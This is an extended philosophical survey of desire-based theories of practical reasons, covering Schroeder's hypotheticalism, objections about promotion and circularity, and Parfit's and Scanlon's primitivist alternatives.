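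In his book, Schroeder writes that if you want to get home on time, you have a reason to do anything that has some chance of getting you there. McPherson answers that practically everything has some chance. Even if you scratch your ear, run the other way or try to drive off a cliff, a quantum miracle might put you at your front door. The argument about Mary's shoes also produces too many reasons. Suppose McPherson's keys are in the kitchen, but he falsely believes that Amy has them. If he also falsely believes that Amy is in the kitchen, he will go there and find his keys. Any false belief might be useful in a similar way, so by the same argument Mary has a reason to believe falsehoods as well as truths.

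Schroeder's official definition is a little stricter. It requires an action to raise the chance of an outcome above what it would be if the person did nothing. This excludes some actions for any single desire, but people have many desires, and an action has to promote only one of them.

The definition also requires the reason to help explain why the action promotes the desire. Schroeder might hope that this prevents an explosion, but McPherson doubts it. The explanation has to be loose enough for Katie's need to explain why helping her promotes something each of us wants. He conjectures that any explanation this loose would also let her need explain why harming her promotes something we want. He hasn't proved this, but it is plausible because nothing in the definition favours helping over harming.

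Schroeder's account of weight works only if, at some stage, there are shared reasons on one side and none on the other. If everyone has a reason to do everything, then everyone has a reason to give more weight to Katie's need and also a reason to give more weight to the film. The same is true at every later stage, so no reason ever outweighs another. Schroeder therefore can't accept all these extra reasons as merely weak, as he does with the reason to eat a car.

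Evers uses the same theory to reach the opposite conclusion, that it yields hardly any reasons that everyone shares. In his example, Mary's wish for shoes gives her no reason to believe a true but very abstract claim in metaphysics, because believing it is no more likely to get her shoes than not believing it. Most of our desires, such as wanting to eat an ice cream or visit our parents, also have so little to do with Katie that helping her is no more likely to satisfy them than doing something else.

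McPherson and Evers can both be right, because they start from different statements by Schroeder. If any chance of success is enough to give someone a reason, there are reasons to do everything. If an action has to make success more likely than some realistic alternative would, many people will have no reason to help Katie. Schroeder needs a relation stricter than the first and looser than the second. McPherson adds that Schroeder would have to show why this relation is the one that matters to reasons, and why it leads to something like ordinary morality when it doesn't depend on what people's desires are for.

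### What Schroeder conceded

Schroeder answered McPherson and Russ Shafer-Landau in the same reply. Shafer-Landau's objections had appeared in *Three problems for Schroeder's hypotheticalism* (2012). According to Schroeder, Shafer-Landau distinguished the ambitious claim that pretty much any desire can explain our moral reasons from the modest claim that each agent has at least one desire that can explain them. Schroeder now thinks the modest claim is the right one for his theory. He also admits that he overstated the difference between his theory and David Velleman's proposal that there is a single desire that everyone must have to count as an agent.

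Both critics objected that uninformed desires shouldn't give people reasons. Schroeder answered that he could easily limit the theory to informed desires, as long as he defined "informed" in non-normative terms. Both critics also doubted that a theory that is neutral about what people want could produce reasons with content as specific as that of moral reasons. He accepted this criticism and attributed his earlier confidence to something like youthful optimism.

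Schroeder himself also worries that moral reasons may not apply to everyone who has reasons, since small children and some clever animals seem to act for reasons but can't appreciate moral ones. Moral reasons may apply only to moral agents, and he tentatively suggests that moral agents are social in a particular way. When an action is wrong, other people have reasons to expect us not to do it and to censure us if we do. Anyone who wants esteem or love, or just not to be despised, then has a reason to live up to those expectations. Schroeder doubts that this is the full explanation, but hopes it is one of several that overlap.

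The suggestion is much easier to believe than the one about shoes. But Liz, as Schroeder described her in 2007, doesn't care whether anyone approves of her. If she has no other social desire of this kind, she either lacks this reason not to torture children or isn't a moral agent, in which case moral reasons don't apply to her. The theory was supposed to show that she has such a reason.

Schroeder still had to find a notion of promotion weak enough to explain moral reasons but not so weak that his account of the weight of reasons would fail. "I honestly don't know if this tightrope walk can be carried off," he wrote. He rejected McPherson's description of how weak the notion was, and was far from sure that his own official definition was right.

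### More likely than what?

Most later work has focused on the definition of promotion, especially its comparison with doing nothing. This comparison creates a problem even in Bradley's case. Suppose that if he does nothing this evening, he will stay on his sofa. Staying away from the party is then the same as doing nothing, so it can't make him more likely to avoid the dancing than doing nothing would. The definition therefore implies that he has no reason to stay away, although part of Schroeder's original example was that he does.

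Evers criticized this comparison early on, and Behrends and DiPaolo (2011) made the criticism more precise in *Finlay and Schroeder on Promoting a Desire*. In one of their cases, Austin will get what he wants if he does nothing at a certain moment, and won't if he does anything else. He obviously has a reason to do nothing, but doing nothing can't make his success more likely than doing nothing. In another case, Julie can get what she wants by pushing a button, but she doesn't know that someone else will make sure she gets it if she doesn't push. Pushing doesn't raise her chance of success, yet it seems to promote her desire.

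Stephen Finlay instead compares an action with what would have happened if the person hadn't done it. Behrends and DiPaolo reply with the example of Debbie, who has three buttons. Buttons A and B would each get her what she wants, but C wouldn't. She pushes A, but if she hadn't, she would have pushed B, so pushing A made no difference to her chances of getting what she wanted. Finlay's account then implies that she had no reason to push A, even though it was certain to work.

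In *Probabilistic Promotion and Ability*, Elson sets the standard for promotion as low as he can. He holds that an action promotes an outcome if it makes the outcome more likely than something else the person could have done would. Buying one of 500 raffle tickets promotes winning, because buying none gives no chance. Pushing A promotes Debbie's desire because she could have pushed C, and staying at home promotes Bradley's because he could have gone to the party. Elson acknowledges that this makes it easy to have a reason. That is a drawback for hypotheticalism, because every action except the least helpful would promote a given desire, which makes McPherson's explosion harder to avoid.

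Another solution is to say that an action promotes an outcome only relative to a particular alternative. Buying one ticket rather than none promotes winning, but buying one rather than ten doesn't. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), Sharadin used this approach against Nick Bostrom's argument that highly intelligent machines would have reason to acquire vast resources almost whatever their goals were. He notes that Schroeder's hope for morality has the same form as Bostrom's argument, since both men look for something that almost any goal would give an agent reason to do.

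Reasons of this comparative kind are easy to find, and we may learn very little from them. Sharadin points out that Brett, whatever he wants, almost certainly has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison, because he will achieve more if he stays alive. This is alarming only if those are his only options. Likewise, almost everyone has a reason to help Katie rather than drink poison. But morality requires a reason to help her rather than walk past, and whether a person has that reason still seems to depend on what he wants.

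## Is the reduction circular if desires are defined by reasons?

Schroeder's definition of a reason contains the word "desire", so his reduction is complete only if someone can say what a desire is without using the word "reason". Scanlon thinks we have to understand desire in terms of taking something to be a reason. A philosopher who accepted both hypotheticalism and Scanlon's account of desire would hold, in simplified form, that:

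- to have a reason to do something is for doing it to promote something one desires;
- to desire something is for certain considerations to keep striking one as reasons for it.

If we replace the word "desires" with the account of desire, we get the claim that to have a reason to do something is for doing it to promote an outcome that one keeps seeming to see reasons for. This explains having a reason in terms of seeming to see reasons. Suppose Ronnie has a reason to go to the party because he wants to dance and going promotes his dancing. On Scanlon's account, wanting to dance consists in things about dancing, such as the rhythm, striking him as reasons to dance. We have then explained his reason to go to the party by saying that he seems to see reasons to dance, which wouldn't help someone who didn't already know what a reason was.

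The reduction is most directly circular on the view Gregory defends in *Might Desires Be Beliefs about Normative Reasons for Action?*, that to desire to do something is to believe that one has a reason to do it. Having a reason to do something would then consist in its promoting something one believes one has a reason to do. Combining the reduction with this view would also make reasons too easy to acquire. A man who irrationally believed that he had a reason to count blades of grass would want to count them, and so he really would have a reason to walk to the nearest lawn. Gregory avoids both problems because he denies that what we have reason to do depends on what we want.

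### How this differs from the charge of incoherence

The incoherence argument was about whether Joe needs a general reason to satisfy his desires before his desire for coffee can give him a reason. Someone who raises the circularity objection can grant Schroeder's constitutive explanation of why Joe doesn't need one. The objection is that Schroeder's account of what having a reason consists in uses the notion of a reason, so it doesn't tell us what a reason is. Schroeder can't reply by offering a constitutive explanation, because the objection is to the constitutive explanation he has already given.

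Tanyi (2017), in *Circularity, Naturalism, and Desire-Based Reasons*, discusses another circle, this one in justification. Korsgaard points out that someone can accept that she has a reason to take the means to her ends and still ask why she should care. The reply that taking the means to her ends is itself one of her ends doesn't help, because it assumes that she should take the means to that end too. Korsgaard aimed this argument at philosophers who think that facts about reasons are irreducible, but Tanyi argues that it also applies to theories that identify reasons with natural facts about desires. A person could know exactly what a reason is and still ask Korsgaard's question, so a good definition wouldn't answer it.

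One answer to Korsgaard would lead a desire-based theorist into a circular definition. Peter Railton, whom Tanyi discusses, suggests that we can trust our desires by default, without first judging that we have reason to. He thinks the role of desire is to track what is valuable, as the role of belief is to track what is true. This makes desires look like a respectable basis for action, but anyone who wanted to reduce reasons to such desires would have to say what value is without mentioning reasons.

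### Schroeder's definition of desire

For most of his book, Schroeder uses "desire" as a placeholder for whatever psychological state explains the difference between Ronnie's reasons and Bradley's, as Gregory notes. Schroeder doesn't argue about what kind of state this is until the eighth chapter. He later summed up his answer as "a motivating state that enables us to act on and respond to reasons". This would be circular if it were his definition, but it may only describe what desires allow us to do, given some other account of what they are.

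If Ronnie needn't think about his desire, it is unclear how he can know that the dancing is a reason for him. In the chapter, Schroeder answers that the desire itself draws Ronnie's attention to the reason. As McPherson roughly describes the account, a desire is a state that leads one to focus on considerations that, given one's beliefs, will tend to promote its object, and to believe that those considerations are reasons. Because Ronnie wants to dance, the news that there will be dancing at the party catches his attention and strikes him as a reason to go. He doesn't have to infer this from a premise about what he wants.

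This resembles Scanlon's idea of directed attention, in which what strikes a person as a reason counts in favour of the thing she wants, as a computer's features seem to be reasons to have it. For Schroeder, what strikes her as a reason instead counts in favour of doing what will get her the thing. The fact that the shop is open until six, for example, might be a reason to go there now.

Schroeder's version suits hypotheticalism better. Suppose Ronnie wants to dance for its own sake, and the rhythm strikes him as a reason to dance. Under hypotheticalism, the rhythm is a reason to dance only if it helps explain why dancing would promote something he wants, and the only relevant thing he wants may be to dance. Combined with Scanlon's account, hypotheticalism would therefore imply that many of our most basic desires involve an illusion. On Schroeder's account, the fact that strikes Ronnie as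 a reason is that there will be dancing at the party, and under hypotheticalism that fact really is a reason for him to go.

McPherson's description still uses the word "reasons" in the part about the beliefs that a desire leads someone to form, but Schroeder could remove that part. The rest mentions only attention, beliefs, promotion and the object of the state, none of which is normative. Schroeder could define desire by this pattern of attention together with a tendency to act, and treat beliefs about reasons as something that desires produce in people who have the concept of a reason. A baby without that concept could then want its mother to pick it up. This definition would also follow his own rule for limiting the theory to informed desires, which was to avoid any "essentially normative clause".

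Dropping the beliefs about reasons removes the circularity, but the definition then applies to too many people. For example, Radio Man, who turns on radios without seeing any point in it, may immediately notice that a radio is silent and that its dial is within reach, and this may prompt him to turn the dial.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an even less welcome case, from Dennis Stampe. A tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and because he is nervous, the belief disposes him to serve that way. This doesn't show that he wants to double-fault. Adding attention to the definition may not exclude him, because he may be unable to stop noticing the angle of his wrist. If he did count as wanting to double-fault, hypotheticalism would imply that he had a reason to hold his wrist at that angle.

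A longer list of dispositions, like the one Copp and Sobel suggest for wanting ice cream, would probably exclude the tennis player, as it excludes people who are disposed to blink but don't want to. He doesn't look for other ways to double-fault, and he doesn't object when his coach corrects his grip.

But the list doesn't exclude a Radio Man who plans his walks around radio shops and protests when someone locks the door. Copp and Sobel readily say that such a man wants to turn on radios. If he denied it, they would ask him what he was doing. They would take him to mean that he doesn't endorse his desire, as they do when an ex-smoker says she has no desire for a cigarette. This seems a fair use of the word "desire", and it means that, according to hypotheticalism, he has a reason to turn on radios.

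Schroeder can tolerate this better than most desire-based theorists. He already accepts that people have very weak reasons to eat their cars, and because he rejects proportionalism, he needn't say that a stronger urge would give Radio Man a stronger reason. But in a version of Quinn's case where nothing counts against turning on the radio, Schroeder's own rules imply that Radio Man has most reason to turn it on, because any reason outweighs none.

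### Reasons that only seem to be there

A hypotheticalist might prefer to keep the appearance of a reason in the definition of desire, because Radio Man sees no reason to do what he does. She can point out that the word "reason" now occurs only in a description of how things seem to someone. People can fear ghosts although there are none, so defining the fear of ghosts doesn't require believing in them. Similarly, the dancing can strike Ronnie as a reason whether or not anybody has any reasons, so nobody needs to have a reason before having a desire.

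This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that the definition presupposes actual reasons, but it doesn't make the definition informative. If we tell someone that ghosts are what people fear when they are afraid of ghosts, she won't learn what a ghost is unless we can also explain what those people have in mind. The hypotheticalist likewise has to explain what it is for something to strike Ronnie as a reason, rather than as a danger or a coincidence. Scanlon can say that Ronnie is using a basic notion that nobody can explain in other terms, but Schroeder can't, because he promised an explanation in non-normative terms.

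Perhaps appearances of reasons resemble perceptions, which are about the things that normally cause them. Schroeder makes a similar comparison to explain how we know our reasons. As McPherson explains it, Ronnie's desire makes the dancing strike him as a reason, and the same desire helps make it true that the dancing is a reason. The appearance and the fact therefore reliably occur together. A hypotheticalist could add that this link makes the appearance an appearance of a reason.

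But we would have to identify Ronnie's desire before we knew what the appearance was about. We can do that if the desire is only a state that directs his attention and prompts him to act, but then the appearance of a reason isn't part of what makes it a desire, and Radio Man again counts as having a desire. If the appearance is part of the desire, we can't say what a desire is without saying what the appearance is about, and we can't say that without mentioning desires.

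An objection McPherson raises against Schroeder's account of knowledge makes the proposal even harder to defend. My desires draw my attention to what would promote their objects, but not the objects of your desires. Yet when Katie needs help, it can strike me that you have a reason to help her just as immediately as it strikes me that I do. Memory differs, because I usually know immediately what I seem to remember but have to work out what you remember.

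Schroeder admitted that his account treats our own reasons differently from other people's, and that this had bothered him for some time. He suggested that we might judge other people's reasons by imagining ourselves in their position, or by applying general judgements. When an action is wrong, we might directly recognise a reason to expect others not to do it, and infer that they have a reason not to. He wasn't persuaded by McPherson's description of the experience, but said that research in developmental psychology could change his mind. Whatever such research finds, Ronnie uses the same concept when he thinks about Bradley's reasons as when he thinks about his own. So the effect of Ronnie's desires on his attention can be only part of what gives him that concept.

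A functionalist would instead define the appearance of a reason by what it does in someone's thinking. Something might count as striking Ronnie as a reason if it inclined him to form an intention and came to mind when others asked him to justify what he had done. This could break the circle, but only if the definition doesn't itself rely on reasons, and asking Ronnie to justify himself is asking for his reasons. If the functionalist drops that condition and mentions only what catches his attention and moves him, she returns to the definition that counts Radio Man as having a desire.

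### Reducing the property but not the concept

"Water" and "H₂O" refer to the same stuff but differ in meaning, and people thought about water long before anybody knew that it was H₂O. Tanyi classes Schroeder as a non-analytical naturalist, meaning he thinks that the property of being a reason is a natural property even though the word "reason" doesn't mean the same as any description in natural terms. This suggests another way to keep the appearance of a reason in the definition of desire. Ronnie needs the concept of a reason to want to dance, but hypotheticalism is only a claim about which property that concept refers to. Since the concept isn't the property, defining desire by the concept and the property by desire need not be circular.

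This is the best defence of such a definition, but it isn't complete. Chemists can say what H₂O is without mentioning anyone's thoughts about water. But the property of being a reason depends on desires, and those desires depend on thoughts that involve the concept of a reason. So to say what the property is, we have to say what makes a thought involve that concept. If we say that the thought refers to the property, the definition is circular. We can avoid the circle by saying that the concept plays a certain role in thinking, but then the hypotheticalist needs the functionalist's description after all.

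We can sometimes give a description of this kind, as with money. A banknote is money partly because people regard it as money, and we can avoid circularity by adding that they accept it in exchange for goods because they expect others to do the same. A hypotheticalist needs a comparable account of what people do when they regard something as a reason. The distinction between concept and property shows that she may be able to find one, but it doesn't supply one.

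### Living with the circle

Some philosophers accept a circular account of colour. They think that what makes a thing red is that it would look red to normal people in normal light. This wouldn't help someone who had never seen colours, but it does imply that redness depends on how things look to us, and that a ripe tomato is still red in the dark. A desire-based theorist could similarly accept that reasons depend on what seem to us to be reasons, and give up on explaining either without the other.

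To match the account of colour, this theorist would have to mention suitable conditions, so that people could sometimes be wrong about their reasons, as they can be about colours. He also could not say that these are the conditions in which people recognise the reasons they have.

A circular theory of this sort might be true, but it would not be hypotheticalism. If we can say what it is for something to seem to be a reason only by using the notion of a reason, Schroeder hasn't shown that everything in his account is non-normative. The reduction then wouldn't explain, as he hoped it would, why people who are otherwise alike can't differ in their reasons.

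### The dilemma, and a definition by feeling

A hypotheticalist who defines desire by attention and motivation alone must therefore accept that Radio Man has a desire and so a reason. She can avoid this by saying that desiring something involves seeing a reason for it, but she then has to explain what seeing a reason is without relying on the notion of a reason.

Defining desires by reasons may not even distinguish them from other states. Copp and Sobel suggest that a reader of computer advertisements might keep seeing reasons to buy a computer without wanting one. If they are right, the definition wrongly counts that reader as wanting a computer, in addition to facing the charge of circularity.

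Smithies and Weiss offer another possibility by explaining desires as dispositions to feel attracted to some things and averse to others. Radio Man feels neither about radios, and the tennis player presumably dreads the double fault. Even a felt compulsion wouldn't be enough for a desire. Smithies and Weiss mention an irresistible urge to vomit, which makes vomiting seem inevitable but not attractive.

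Whether this definition avoids the circle depends on what makes a feeling positive or negative. On one view, a feeling is positive because of what it represents. Ronnie's attraction to dancing, for example, would represent dancing as having value. But Schroeder thinks we should understand value in terms of reasons, so for him the feeling would represent dancing as something Ronnie has reason to want or do, and the definition would be circular after all.

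Smithies and Weiss lean towards the alternative, that the feeling represents only Ronnie's dancing, but represents it in a positive way. Dreading a dance and longing for it could then have the same content. The feeling doesn't have to represent reasons or values, so a hypotheticalist can say that to have a reason to act is for the action to promote something one is disposed to feel attracted to.

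Some positive and negative feelings don't seem to involve reasons at all, which counts against a critic who may suspect that "positive" is just a disguised way of saying "as if there were a reason for it". Smithies and Weiss give the example of a shoulder massage that feels pleasant for a while and then becomes unpleasant because it has gone on too long, although the sensation is the same. A baby could feel that change. Smithies and Weiss think that the positive or negative quality is a kind of feeling in its own right, which we can't identify with a tendency to act. This leaves a feeling unexplained, but Schroeder promised to do without normative notions, not to explain feelings.

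To avoid circularity, Schroeder would have to adopt Smithies and Weiss's definition of desire without their arguments for it. They infer that Radio Man has no desire from the premise that he has no reason. They also say that feeling attracted to something gives a person a reason to believe that it has some value. They can rely on these claims because they aren't trying to reduce reasons to anything. If Schroeder defined desires partly as states that give reasons, his reduction would again be circular.

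Cases in which feelings and desires seem to differ do little to undermine this definition. In *Might Desires Be Beliefs about Normative Reasons for Action?*, Gregory distinguishes the feeling of hunger from the desire to eat. Someone on a religious fast may feel hungry and not want to eat, and a guest may want to eat out of politeness without being hungry. But the guest may feel averse to offending the host. If the person fasting feels only an ache in her stomach, that isn't attraction, and if food does attract her, it is natural to say that she wants to eat and has resolved not to.

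The more serious problem is that only creatures with feelings can now have reasons. Smithies and Weiss describe an "affective zombie", a creature that feels no attraction or aversion but has states that motivate it just as our feelings motivate us. On this definition, it would have no desires, so hypotheticalism would imply that it had no reason to do anything, however elaborate its plans. Some philosophers will welcome this result, since the creature doesn't mind what happens to it, but others will think that a creature able to pursue a project for years must have some reason to take the next step. Even so, defining desires by feeling is the most promising way out of the dilemma.

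### Is Scanlon's account circular too?

Defenders of the desire-based theory can also accuse their critics of circularity. Scanlon says that a judgement-sensitive attitude, such as a belief or an intention, is by its nature one that should respond to certain judgements about reasons. Copp and Sobel argue that this is circular if it is meant to explain what such attitudes are.

Suppose a woman believes that her train leaves at six. On this reading, her state is a belief partly because it ought to respond to her beliefs about the evidence, such as her belief that the timetable is up to date. But that state is a belief partly because it ought to respond to further beliefs about evidence, and so on, so we never learn what a belief is.

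Scanlon could try to avoid the circularity by denying that judgements about reasons are beliefs. He has some sympathy for the view, which Copp and Sobel associate with Allan Gibbard, that these judgements express a special attitude. The woman's belief would then depend on attitudes of another kind, and the account of belief would no longer mention beliefs. Copp and Sobel reply that the account of judgements about reasons would then be circular. A judgement about reasons would still be a judgement-sensitive attitude, so any account of what it is would have to say that it ought to respond to judgements about reasons.

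A similar difficulty arises about enjoyment. Copp and Sobel suspect that enjoying an experience involves wanting it to continue, which on Scanlon's account means seeing a reason for it to continue. That reason can't be that the experience is enjoyable, since it counts as enjoyable partly because the person sees such a reason. Scanlon could answer that the person is responding to qualities of the experience itself, such as the taste and cold of ice cream. This avoids the circularity, but the objection about small children remains.

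The functionalist reading of Scanlon is a better way to avoid the circularity about belief. On this reading, the "ought" would follow from what a belief is without being part of it. Scanlon would have to drop his objection that Radio Man's state is purely functional, but this is a fairly small concession.

Circularity is a more serious problem for Schroeder than for Scanlon because Schroeder is trying to explain what a reason is. Scanlon uses reasons to explain desire and doesn't claim to explain reasons themselves, so his account of desire can mention them without being circular. His account of belief needs correcting, but the correction doesn't change his view of reasons. Schroeder's Hypotheticalism fails as a reduction if its account of desire mentions reasons even once without explaining them. Schroeder can avoid that by defining desire in terms of feeling, but he would then have to defend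 the claim that a creature without feelings has no reason to do anything.

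## If desires do not explain reasons, what does?

Scanlon and Parfit think that we can't explain in other terms what a reason is, a view philosophers call primitivism about reasons. On their view, if a man has burned his hand, the fact that cold water would ease the pain is itself a reason for him to turn on the tap. His wanting the pain to stop isn't what makes that fact a reason.

Parfit points out that saying the fact "counts in favour of" turning on the tap only means that it "is a reason for" doing so. He compares the concept of a reason with those of time and necessity, which we use easily but can't define. Scanlon calls his version of this view Reasons Fundamentalism. According to a review of his 2014 book *Being Realistic About Reasons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he denies both that truths about reasons are truths about the natural world and that we can explain them using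 an idea of rationality that doesn't already involve reasons.

For primitivists, reasons can be ordinary facts, such as the fact that cold water eases burns, so they don't have to believe in mysterious objects. Only the way this fact counts in favour of turning on the tap can't be explained in other terms. Parfit is also inclined to do without a special property of goodness. We prefer a good drug to a bad one because it is safe and effective, and its being good isn't a third reason to prefer it. Calling it good just means that it has features, such as safety, that give us reasons. Scanlon calls this the buck-passing view of value.

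*Reason fundamentalism and what is wrong with it* separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that we can't reduce normative facts to non-normative ones, and the second is that reasons are the most basic normative facts. Someone could accept the first and still define reasons in terms of another normative notion, such as what people ought to do. The first claim is the one that conflicts with hypotheticalism.

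Parfit thinks the most important reasons are reasons for wanting things. Hume imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man wants to be healthy because sickness is painful, but Hume thought it absurd to ask why he hates pain. Hume wrote that something must be "desirable on its own account". Parfit remarks that, by his own theory, Hume should have written "desired". Parfit thinks that what pain is like gives the man a reason both to want to avoid it for its own sake and to exercise. A desire-based theory can say that he has a reason to want health as a means to avoiding pain, but not that he has a reason to want to avoid pain for its own sake.

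Smith argues in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics* that the concept of a reason may not be as basic as Parfit and Scanlon believe. Someone's fingerprints on a gun are a reason to believe that he held it because they are evidence that he did. Smith expects that we can explain evidence in other terms, perhaps with the help of probability theory. If we can, but reasons for wanting and acting have no explanation, then the concept of a reason groups unrelated things together, like the concept of being either a number or a dog. Smith prefers Judith Jarvis Thomson's proposal that a reason for a belief or a desire is evidence that it is correct. A belief is correct if it is true, and a desire is correct if its object is desirable. For Smith, a thing is desirable, very roughly, if we would want it if we were fully informed and rational.

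This would give all reasons something in common, but it seems to count the wrong facts as reasons. If a reliable critic tells you that a film is worth seeing but doesn't say why, you have evidence that seeing it is desirable. Yet your reasons to want to see it are presumably the jokes and the acting, not the critic's word. Smith also admits that he isn't sure about the details of the account of evidence. And a primitivist can say that calling something evidence already means that it counts in favour of a belief, in which case the same relation is left unexplained for both beliefs and desires.

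### Can a desire add a reason?

Jonathan Dancy and Parfit argue that desires are not among the facts that give us reasons, which would not follow merely from our being unable to define reasons. Suppose Anna wants to learn Portuguese because she is moving to Lisbon. The move gives her a reason both to want to learn the language and to study it, so counting her desire as a further reason to study would count the move twice. Ben also wants to learn Portuguese, but he sees nothing useful, enjoyable or interesting in it, and he is right. He has no reason to want to learn it that could also be a reason to study, and Dancy thinks his desire can't create one.

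In *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, Heathwood considers this perhaps the strongest argument against the idea that desires give reasons. Like Korsgaard's objection about ends, it assumes that a desire with no reason behind it is arbitrary. Parfit says that desire-based theories are "built on sand".

A defender of such theories will ask why a desire needs a reason behind it. Shemmer (2013) reconstructs an answer in *Self-Governance, Reasons and Self-Determination*. Suppose Ben's desire gives him a reason to study, but he has no reason to keep the desire. Then it wouldn't be irrational for him to get rid of the desire, if he could, and his reason to study would disappear with it. But a rational person can't get rid of her reasons at will. So a desire that gives someone a reason to act must also give her a reason to keep the desire. Dancy and Parfit think that no desire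 can do that.

Shemmer accepts everything except the last step. In the theory he has in mind, a desire gives a person reasons only if she endorses it, meaning roughly that she has a settled policy of treating it as a reason. Such a desire is part of who she is, and he thinks it can give her a reason to stay that way. Parfit's counterexample is a desire to be in pain later, which he thinks gives no one a reason to keep the desire. Shemmer replies that most of us have policies against indulging passing wishes that would hurt us, so the desire gives most of us no reasons, and that our intuition only reflects this. His reply isn't very convincing, because Parfit's verdict seems just as clear about the rare person who does endorse the desire.

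A better reply is that people don't need a reason to keep whatever their reasons depend on. A visitor to Paris has a reason to buy a metro ticket. She would lose that reason if she went home, but she can have it without having a reason to stay. Likewise, if Ben's desire is a background condition of his reason, as Schroeder thinks desires are, he can lose the reason by losing interest in Portuguese, without having ignored anything. Dancy could say that the ticket matters only because the visitor has something worthwhile to do in Paris. But whether all reasons depend on something worthwhile is in dispute, so the argument won't persuade anyone who thinks that Ben has a reason to study.

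### The agony argument

Parfit's other main argument starts from a reason that nearly everyone accepts. Sobel, in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, calls it the agony argument and notes that it is the only one of Parfit's arguments against desire-based theories that Parfit describes as decisive. In outline:

1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid agony in the future, whatever they now want.
2. According to desire-based theories, what people have reason to do now depends on what they now want, or on what they would now want if they had thought carefully about the facts.
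3. Someone could think carefully about the facts and still not want to avoid future agony.
4. So desire-based theories imply that this person has no reason to avoid it.
5. So desire-based theories are false.

Parfit describes a smoker who doesn't care about her later life and wouldn't come to care no matter how well she deliberated. If she gets lung cancer, it will frustrate many strong desires that she doesn't have yet. He also imagines someone who chooses agony tomorrow to avoid mild pain now. Many defenders of desire-based theories say that some people have no reason to be moral, but as Sobel points out, it is much harder to say that some people have no reason to avoid agony.

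A person in agony wants it to stop, but that desire doesn't help with the third step. People can be indifferent to future pain that is, in the philosopher Henry Sidgwick's phrase, "foreseen but not fore felt". A vivid and accurate idea of the pain would remove most of this indifference, but Sobel grants that it might not remove all of it.

Sobel rejects the second step instead. He thinks a desire-based theory can include the Reasons Transfer Principle, according to which if you will have a reason to get something later, you have a reason now to make it easier to get. The smoker will hate the pain when it comes and so will have a reason to avoid it, which gives her a reason to stop smoking now. Parfit would say that only an objectivist can require people to care about something. Sobel answers that the principle doesn't specify what is worth caring about, and doesn't apply until a person comes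 to care about something for no reason. He compares it to the rule that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk should prefer tea to milk. That rule restricts what people may want, but nobody considers it objectivist. If Parfit still insists on calling the resulting theory objectivist, Sobel advises his allies to give up the label and keep the theory, since it would still trace every reason to concerns that people have no reason to have.

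Heathwood thinks the dispute is about more than a label. Williams and others defend the desire-based theory by saying that a reason has to be able to move the person who has it. The smoker's future desires can't move her now, however clearly she thinks about them, so anyone who accepts that argument has to deny that they give her reasons. This is a good objection to philosophers who follow Williams, but Heathwood acknowledges that it applies only to people who rely on arguments like his. It doesn't affect someone who starts from cases like Ronnie's. The principle also has awkward results. If a kind man knows that he will turn cruel and want to torture people, the principle seems to imply that he has a reason to start collecting the equipment. Sobel calls such cases difficult and sets them aside.

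Smith tries to show that a desire-based theory can reach Parfit's conclusion without adding a principle about the future. He thinks a fully rational person has two capacities, to form beliefs for good reasons and to achieve what she wants. These can conflict, as in wishful thinking. Smith argues that such a person's psychology is fully coherent only if she strongly wants to protect both capacities, now and later, in herself and in other people. Because agony makes it impossible to think clearly or pursue one's aims, anyone fully rational would want to avoid it, which on Smith's definition makes avoiding it desirable. Parfit had objected that desire-based theories require people only to deliberate in the right way and never to want particular things. Smith replies that Parfit confuses the basic claims of such a theory with what follows from them.

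Smith is right that a theory may imply that rational people have particular desires without requiring those desires at the start. But the argument gives a strange account of what is wrong with agony. A patient in a dentist's chair may have nothing to decide or do for the next minute. A minute of agony would hardly interfere with her plans, yet she has a very strong reason to avoid it because of how it would feel. Smith also doesn't fully defend the claim that coherence requires her to care about her later capacities, let alone other people's, which someone who shares the smoker's outlook will question.

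The agony argument also applies to Hypotheticalism, because Schroeder's definition mentions only desires the person has. He could say that avoiding agony would promote almost anything the smoker wants now. But that reply would depend on the loose notion of promotion that caused his problem with Katie, and it wouldn't help if the agony came after everything the smoker now wants had been settled.

### Chocolate and vanilla

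The example of agony supports objectivism, but choosing an ice cream flavour seems to support the view that reasons come from desires. A woman in the mood for chocolate has more reason to order chocolate than vanilla, seemingly because she wants it. Hardly anyone thinks chocolate is objectively the better flavour. Scanlon and Parfit therefore say, as they do in other cases, that her reason is the pleasure she will get.

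Sobel (2005), in *Pain for objectivists*, argued that this appeal to pleasure fails and that a desire-based account of such reasons has no plausible rival yet. Pleasure seems to depend on desire, an objection that Copp and Sobel also raised against Scanlon. Heathwood lists basking in the sun, drinking lemonade, doing a sudoku and watching a play, and finds no single feeling that they all produce. Pleasantness also doesn't seem to be a quality that very different experiences share, in the way that very different sounds can all be loud. The sound of fingernails on a blackboard torments some people and doesn't bother others, and it would be odd to say that one group is wrong about how unpleasant it is. The smell of a perfume can also stay the same while we go from liking it to being sick of it. Heathwood concludes that an experience is pleasant because the person having it wants to be having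 it.

Smithies and Weiss would reject this, since they treat the pleasant quality as a feeling in its own right. Their view may not help an objectivist much, because Heathwood, like Copp and Sobel, finds it hard to see why a mere sensation should give a reason to someone who felt it and didn't care about it.

Parfit came to accept that a sensation is pleasant or painful only because we like or dislike it, and that we have no reasons for these likings. But he denied that likings are desires, because we can want a sensation that we expect to have tomorrow but can like only one we are having now, and because events can fulfil a desire but not a liking. Sobel replies that there are many kinds of desire, and that likings may be one kind even if they differ from the rest. He adds that the classification hardly matters, because the dispute is about whether our attitudes for and against things are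 the source of our reasons, and liking is as much such an attitude as wanting.

Heathwood agrees with Sobel that pleasure depends on desire but denies that this refutes objectivism. First, the woman isn't eating the ice cream yet, so the desire that will make it pleasant is a future one. A desire-based theory that counts only present desires can't explain her reason. Second, the desire is only part of what gives her the reason. Suppose that gaining knowledge is good for people and so gives them a reason to read the newspaper. People can know only what is true, but it doesn't follow that they have a reason to make things true at random. Similarly, Heathwood says, experiencing a taste while wanting it is a good state to be in, though neither part gives a reason by itself. The woman has a reason to get into that state even if she doesn't now want to.

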